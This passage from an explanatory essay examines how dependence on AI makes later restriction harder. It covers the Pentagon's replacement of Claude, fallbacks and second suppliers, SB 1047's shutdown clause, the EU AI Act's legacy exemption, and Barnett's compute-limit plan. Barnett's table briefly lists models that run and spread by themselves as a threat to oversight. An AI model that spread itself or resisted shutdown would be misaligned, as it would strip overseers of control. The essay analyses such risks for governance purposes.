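The substitutes were also nearly ready. Before the order, Elon Musk's company xAI had agreed to let the military use its Grok model on classified systems, although *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who said Grok was unlikely to be a like-for-like replacement. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the blacklisting. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were already running on the department's unclassified systems.

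The department could also speed up its own approvals because it largely sets and applies its own security requirements, whereas a bank replacing an AI model has to satisfy an outside regulator. It may have met the timetable by giving security reviews priority, or by testing less. Less testing could lead to mistakes later.

### Whether the new models perform as well

Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. In March, however, an IT contractor had told Air Force Times that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

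These opinions are six months apart, and models improved quickly in that time. A model from September may well be better than the Claude that staff used in March, but so might a newer Claude. Measuring what the department lost would require comparing its present models with the version of Claude it would otherwise be using, and no such comparison seems to be public. Sankar's statement that there was no operational impact is weak evidence, because Palantir profits when customers believe they can easily switch models on its platform.

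One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to features missing from the department's unclassified AI platform, such as the ability to build agents, and not to the models available there.

As far as public reporting shows, the department has not published the cost of the move. Contractors bore some of it. Their trade associations told the California court that contracts were terminated, workflows were disrupted, and members had to re-engineer products that included Claude. The case shows that removing Claude was feasible, but not that it was cheap or that the military's work didn't suffer.

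### Replacing a supplier is easier than giving up AI

While the department was removing Claude, it came to rely more on AI. In September an official said that more than 100,000 personnel used Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). According to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the platform had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. One official told Vincent that staff could not bring in work unless they had run it through AI at least once.

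An organisation that can get what it needs from another supplier still depends on a class of technology if no other kind of method can do the work. The Pentagon ended its dependence on Anthropic by turning to xAI, OpenAI, Google and open-weight models, which customers can run themselves, but this did not reduce its dependence on AI.

Sankar's figures allow a rough comparison between losing Claude and losing all such models. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it with AI in four hours. If two weeks means ten eight-hour days, the old method took 4,000 hours of work. If Claude's replacement were half as fast, a figure chosen only for illustration, losing Claude would add four hours of work to each plan, while losing all such models would add 3,996.

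Sankar has a reason to exaggerate, and some of the saving comes from Maven's other tools rather than language models. But even if the old method took only 400 hours, losing every model would add about 100 times as much work as losing Claude. The department would also need to find 50 people who still knew how to plan strikes by hand, and perhaps restore some of the older systems that Maven replaced.

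The department still depends on Palantir. Toh and Mullins point out that Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the military, although public money paid for its development. Having several models would not help much if Palantir withdrew or refused a change the department wanted.

The availability of rival models also weakened Anthropic's safety limits. In January 2026 Hegseth had ordered the department to include "any lawful use" terms in every contract for AI services, and Michael wanted all the suppliers on "the same exact terms". Anthropic was like a pharmacy chain that adopts a costly safeguard alone and loses customers to its rivals. Google had set a precedent in 2018, when it withdrew from Project Maven, the programme that produced the present platform, after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir took over its contract.

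The department may still face some limits like Anthropic's. Scientific American reports that OpenAI first accepted the department's terms, then hastily added limits on surveillance after criticism from its staff and the public. Toh and Mullins say that the new agreements appear to give the department more control over how it uses the models. How much more depends on the contracts' terms and whether anyone outside the department can check that it follows them.

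Changing suppliers also doesn't reduce risks that all the models share. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published by Newsweek in November 2026, describes a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. If over-reliance did contribute, replacing Claude with ChatGPT would not fix that problem.

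A law that applied to every supplier would stop the department from avoiding a limit by switching suppliers. Whether the department could comply would depend on what the law restricted. If it had to remove all language models from Maven, it would have no ready substitute and would have to return to something like its old planning methods. Anthropic's two limits were much narrower. Since Claude had no connection to weapons in March, a ban on fully autonomous weapons would have disrupted little of the military's use of it at the time. The same ban would disrupt more if the department later connected language models to its weapons and came to rely on the models to fire them.

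## Ways to keep later restriction possible

The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months, largely because rival models were nearly ready. Other organisations can deliberately prepare for a restriction. In the pharmacy example, an immediate shutdown with a 360-day wait for a substitute cost £820 million, at £2 million a day plus £100 million for conversion. An organisation can act in advance to shorten the wait and reduce the daily and conversion costs, and governments can make the restriction harder to block. These measures all take money or effort now, and any of them can fail.

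### What an organisation can do for itself

A second supplier mainly shortens the wait for a replacement. If the chain sends a tenth of its orders through a rival forecasting system, it already has the contract, the connections and some staff who know how that system behaves. If it could then move the rest in 30 days, the shutdown would cost £160 million. The chain would have to pay for two contracts and test every change twice, and it would probably lose a bulk discount. The arrangement fails if the second supplier can't handle all the orders, or if both systems share the fault. Having a choice of suppliers can also weaken any one supplier's safety limits, as it did at the Pentagon.

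Standard interfaces reduce the work of conversion. If every forecasting system reads the same sales records and returns orders in the same format, engineers don't have to rebuild the delivery software around each one. The chain must still test the replacement, because two systems with the same interface can behave differently. The chain also gives up features that only one supplier offers, and the industry has to spend time agreeing on the format. A poor standard can also become hard to change, as in Arthur's model.

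A rehearsed fallback reduces the daily loss during a shutdown. Suppose the chain keeps 20 planners, at a total of £1 million a year, who could halve the loss by ordering the most important medicines by hand. Four times a year it switches the system off for a day to rehearse, which costs £1 million each time. The fallback then costs £5 million a year and would save £360 million in a 360-day shutdown, so it is worth having if the chance of needing such a shutdown is above about 1.4% a year, or once in 72 years.

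Rehearsals can easily be less demanding than a real loss of the system. Managers may choose a quiet day, warn everyone, or leave the system's forecasts visible on a second screen. Banks, for example, need not make a live switch when they test their exit plans. Regular practice may also be too little to maintain skill. In Park and colleagues' simulation, people who did 20% of tasks without AI kept less than a third of full skill. The fallback may also need the same network or records as the system it replaces. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about whole societies, which may rely on the same institutions and infrastructure to prevent a disaster and to recover from it.

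With staged adoption, the chain might automate 200 of its 1,000 shops first. The other 800 would keep their planners and their arrangements with wholesalers, and managers could compare the two groups. But if the system beats human planners by £500,000 a day across the whole chain, the chain gives up £400,000 a day by leaving out 800 shops, or £36 million over a 90-day trial. A trial can also miss harms that appear only at scale. A manufacturer may keep making a rare medicine when 200 shops stop ordering it, but close the production line when 1,000 do.

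Contract rights can save months of argument when a customer later wants to restrict a system. The most useful are probably the rights to suspend the system without penalty, require changes to it, inspect records of its decisions, and get the supplier's help in switching to another system. Suppliers will charge for these rights, and a right to stop the system won't help much if a pharmacy chain has no other way to order medicines. The customer holds these rights and may not want to use them when patients bear the harm.

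### How switching costs affect a supplier's safety work

A customer who can't easily leave may also get a less safe product. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a supplier that decides how open to inspection its system will be and how much to spend on preventing harm. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. Monitoring produces evidence that the customer can use to recover some of its losses, but the evidence is worth less if the customer can't credibly threaten to leave. The share of a loss that the customer can recover with good evidence is

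δ / (1 + s),

where δ is the share it could recover if switching were free and s is the switching cost. When s is 1, the customer recovers half of δ, and when s is 9, only a tenth. The locked-in customer therefore monitors less, regulators get less evidence, and the supplier has less reason to prevent harm. The supplier still meets the minimum that buyers require for documentation, which is why Burnat and Davidson call the result "proxy compliance".

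In the worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the supplier does nothing. The supplier reduces this to 37% when the switching cost is 9, and to 27% when it is 1. Adding strong independent audits reduces it to zero. These numbers illustrate the model and are not estimates of real risks.

The audits alone reduce the harm to zero. With the same settings, audits that strong would also eliminate it at a switching cost of 9. In this model, independent inspection therefore does more for safety than easy switching. But Burnat and Davidson warn that auditors and the companies they audit may share an interest in merely appearing rigorous, and such audits would add little. The model also has only one supplier, so it can't show how competition would change the result.

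### Approvals that expire

A regulator who wants to restrict an approved system normally has to justify the restriction, but if the approval expires after three years, the supplier has to justify renewing it. Expiry therefore makes a restriction politically easier but not technically easier. It also means repeated paperwork, and customers may hesitate to build on a system that could lose its approval.

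Renewal can become automatic once people depend on what is expiring. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. Congress passed it in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The deadlines gave critics a regular chance to bargain, and the 2024 renewal added some limits on the FBI's searches. A regulator would probably have more power at renewal if it could choose something milder than complete withdrawal, such as stopping new sales while existing customers prepare to leave. Similar intermediate conditions got the American railways to finish installing their braking system.

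### The shutdown clause in California's vetoed bill

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers of the largest AI models to have a way to switch them off. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and some models adapted from them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to build the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" and describe in detail the conditions in which it would do so. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control. When shutting down, the developer would have had to "take into account, as appropriate" the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, which the bill defined as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, public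 health or safety.

The bill imposed these duties before anyone could depend on the model, when a shutdown mechanism is easiest to build. It also recognised that a sudden shutdown can do harm, but a developer may not know who would be harmed. A hospital might buy scheduling software from a company that rents the model through a cloud provider, and the shutdown clause did not require anyone to identify such indirect users. The clause also gave no method for weighing the disruption to a hospital against the danger of leaving the model on. A developer that wanted to delay a shutdown could therefore have cited its customers' dependence as a reason.

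A stronger clause might require developers to keep a list of critical users and plan the order in which to disconnect them. It would also need to require the hospital to keep a fallback, because only the hospital can do much to reduce the disruption. No developer could switch off copies that others had downloaded and controlled, and the definition of a full shutdown excluded those copies.

Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, not by whether people used them in risky settings. This criticism is fair with respect to dependence, because a cheap forecasting system could fall far below the threshold even if every pharmacy in California relied on it.

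### AI already in use under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, education and critical infrastructure. Suppliers of these systems must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight, and show through a conformity assessment that they have done so. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these duties and rewrote part of Article 111, which covers AI already on the market. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the whole article as it now stands:

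| Type of AI | Counts as existing if on the market before | Must comply |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk system for a listed use, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Only after a significant design change |
| High-risk system in a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 | Only after a significant design change |
| High-risk system intended for public authorities | The same dates | By 2 August 2030 in any case |
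| Component of certain large EU databases | 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |
| General-purpose model | 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| Generator of text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2026, for marking its output |

Article 111 of the AI Act does not exempt anyone from the Act's outright prohibitions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act does not cover purely military systems.

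The first two rows have no final date. Before the amendments, the law firm Hogan Lovells pointed out that product-safety law usually sets a deadline for removing non-compliant products from the market, and that the AI Act does not. According to the European Commission's *Recital 177*, an explanatory passage in the original Act, the exemption gives businesses legal certainty and time to adapt, and lets people keep using their systems.

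The exemption covers future sales as well as systems already in use. A supplier that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can still sell identical copies in 2035 without meeting the high-risk requirements, because the exemption depends on when the first unit of that type and model reached the EU market.

#### What counts as a significant change

The exemption ends when a system undergoes "significant changes" in its design. The European Commission treats this as equivalent to a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. This definition is hard to apply to an exempt system, which may never have had a conformity assessment. *Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, therefore advises companies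 to document a system's design before the cut-off date and control changes carefully afterwards.

The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may count as substantial modifications. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper in a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, considers harder cases. If a retailer's hiring tool starts judging existing staff for promotion, using their performance records and video recordings, that is probably a substantial modification. It is less clear if the retailer retrains the tool on the past year's applications, or if the supplier replaces the language model inside it.

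Updating one program can also make others that rely on it less safe. CERRE describes a hospital where one program scores patients' risk before surgery and two others use the score, one to advise on anaesthetic doses and one to set alarm levels on the ward. A planned update improves the first program but shifts its scores, so the other two receive inputs outside the range their makers tested. The combined system becomes riskier, although no single program has undergone a substantial modification.

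#### The incentive to deploy early and then change nothing

These rules reward suppliers for releasing a system before the cut-off date and then not changing it. The 2026 amendments gave them more time by postponing the cut-off for high-risk systems, which was originally 2 August 2026. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, who called the exemption "a loophole" and warned that the riskiest systems, which have the most obligations, benefit most from it. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, said that a hiring system released in time might stay outside the Act indefinitely.

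Suppose that bringing a hiring tool into compliance would cost its supplier €5 million, and a major improvement would earn it €3 million. The supplier would make the improvement if it had to comply anyway. But if the improvement would end the tool's exemption, the supplier would lose €2 million by making it, so it would leave the tool as it is. It would do so even if the improvement would spare job applicants €10 million of harm, because the supplier doesn't bear that harm.

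The incentive might even discourage safeguards, because a supplier might worry that voluntarily retrofitting one would make the whole Act apply to its product. CERRE lists new filters, altered safety thresholds and different arrangements for human oversight among the changes that could affect compliance. For most safeguards the worry is probably mistaken. Under the EU's general product guidance, the test is whether a change creates new hazards or increases risk, and software updates count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes end the exemption. It could remove the doubt by stating that a change which only reduces risk does not.

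Some suppliers will be able to leave a system unchanged for longer than others. A hiring tool that runs on a rented language model has to change when the developer retires that model, perhaps within a year or two, and the replacement might end the exemption. A bank that runs its own small credit-scoring model could leave it unchanged for a decade. The cut-off dates haven't arrived, so nobody can yet count the systems that will stay exempt. Still, Article 111 lets a private supplier decide whether to make the change that triggers its duties. That makes it weaker than the American backfit rule, which lets the nuclear regulator order a change to an old reactor if it can justify the cost.

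### Barnett's plan to limit new training

Article 111 deals with systems already in use. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to stop anyone from building far more dangerous ones. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI a threat to human survival.

Under the plan that Barnett analyses, governments would forbid training runs above a set amount of computing. They would gather large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that would weaken the limit, and check each other's compliance. People could still run existing models. The plan targets training because a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so inspectors would have far fewer sites to watch.

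Barnett then rates 15 developments that could make such a plan unworkable by how easily governments could reverse them:

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient algorithms; new AI methods; creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of models that can run and spread by themselves |
| Difficult | Untracked existing chips; untracked chip production; training spread across small sites; failed research restrictions; **societal dependence and public support**; geopolitical changes |
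| Reversible | Evasion of chip monitoring; AI companies' influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

More efficient algorithms could remove the option of later restriction. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the lowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years. At the highest, it would take about 28 in two years, so inspectors would have to find very small groups of chips.

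Barnett expects dependence to make restraint politically harder, because the immediate losses from restraint become more obvious as AI spreads through the economy, the military and private life. It seems reasonable to rate this dependence as difficult, rather than almost impossible, to reverse, since countries eventually gave up leaded petrol and CFCs. But the rating is a judgement, not a measurement. Calling AI companies' influence reversible seems optimistic if Callander is right that an industry's political power grows with its market.

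#### Whether the plan solves the dependence problem

For people who rely on today's systems, a limit on training is a much milder restriction than a shutdown. The pharmacy's system would keep running, so the chain would have no daily losses and wouldn't need a substitute. GPT-4o's users could have kept their model. The main drawback would be the loss of future improvements, and investors who built data centres expecting continued progress would lose money.

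The plan does not help when the fault is in a system that people already use. The pharmacy's patients would still go without their medicines. If hundreds of banks rely on a model that misses one kind of fraud, a ban on training larger models leaves the fraud undetected. Engineers might need to train a replacement, which the ban could prevent, although Barnett would permit small training runs and some for narrow, safe purposes. Organisations could also keep building existing models into more of their work during the freeze, so their dependence could grow.

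The plan also assumes that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous. If somebody later found that one of them was, governments would have to control who ran it, even on small groups of chips. Deleting the model would not be enough, because a country cannot reliably prove to another that every copy is gone. If states couldn't trust the monitoring, they might have to disconnect their AI chips, and everyone who relied on those chips would lose their systems at once. Barnett recognises this difficulty, which is the main reason for wanting limits before such a model exists. A limit on training therefore can't replace fallbacks and second suppliers, which make it possible to restrict the systems already in use.

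### The case against acting early

Delay can do more harm than the system would have done. Suppose the pharmacy chain had waited a year to learn about the risks of automated ordering. It would have avoided £50 million of harm but lost about £180 million of benefit, at £500,000 a day. The balance could be different for a system that might cause a catastrophe, but then the decision depends on a probability that nobody can estimate well. Barnett argues that governments should act early because they may not recognise a point of no return until they have passed it. Because of the same uncertainty, they could restrict AI years too early and lose its benefits in the meantime.

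Early rules also tend to contain mistakes. The EU passed the AI Act in 2024, before the technical standards companies needed for compliance were ready. Two years later, it acknowledged that the delay in those standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It also narrowed the Act's definition of a safety component, because the original definition risked classifying too many systems as high-risk. The original Act also had no explicit ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, and such tools had since spread widely.

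The EU corrected these mistakes within two years, however, so early rules can be changed. Its new ban on such images took effect on 2 December 2026, and Article 111 does not exempt existing systems from it. The ban restricted technology already in wide use, but it was unusually easy to impose because few people could argue publicly that they depended on what it forbids. California's bill allowed for lawmakers' limited knowledge by letting a state agency change the computing threshold from 2027.

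The chain's fallback costs £5 million a year, and if the true chance of a long shutdown is one in a thousand, the money would be better spent elsewhere. Croy's objection to Collingridge applies here, because managers can't judge whether the fallback is worth its cost without some idea of the risk. They should also count the chance of a cyberattack, an outage or a supplier's bankruptcy, since a fallback is useful in those cases too. Marks and Spencer's estimated loss of £300 million, for example, had nothing to do with regulation. Fallbacks are therefore easier to justify than a measure that is useful only if a regulator intervenes.

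Rivals may not wait either. A law can bind competitors within one country, but Barnett accepts that a country that slows AI development alone risks falling behind. The plan therefore relies on international inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, but Barnett thinks today's leaders are unlikely to agree to anything similar for AI unless they fear a catastrophe.

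This objection is strong against a long pause by one country or company, but much weaker against modest precautions. The pharmacy's fallback would take less than 3% of the chain's yearly gain from automated ordering, so a rival without one would not get far ahead.
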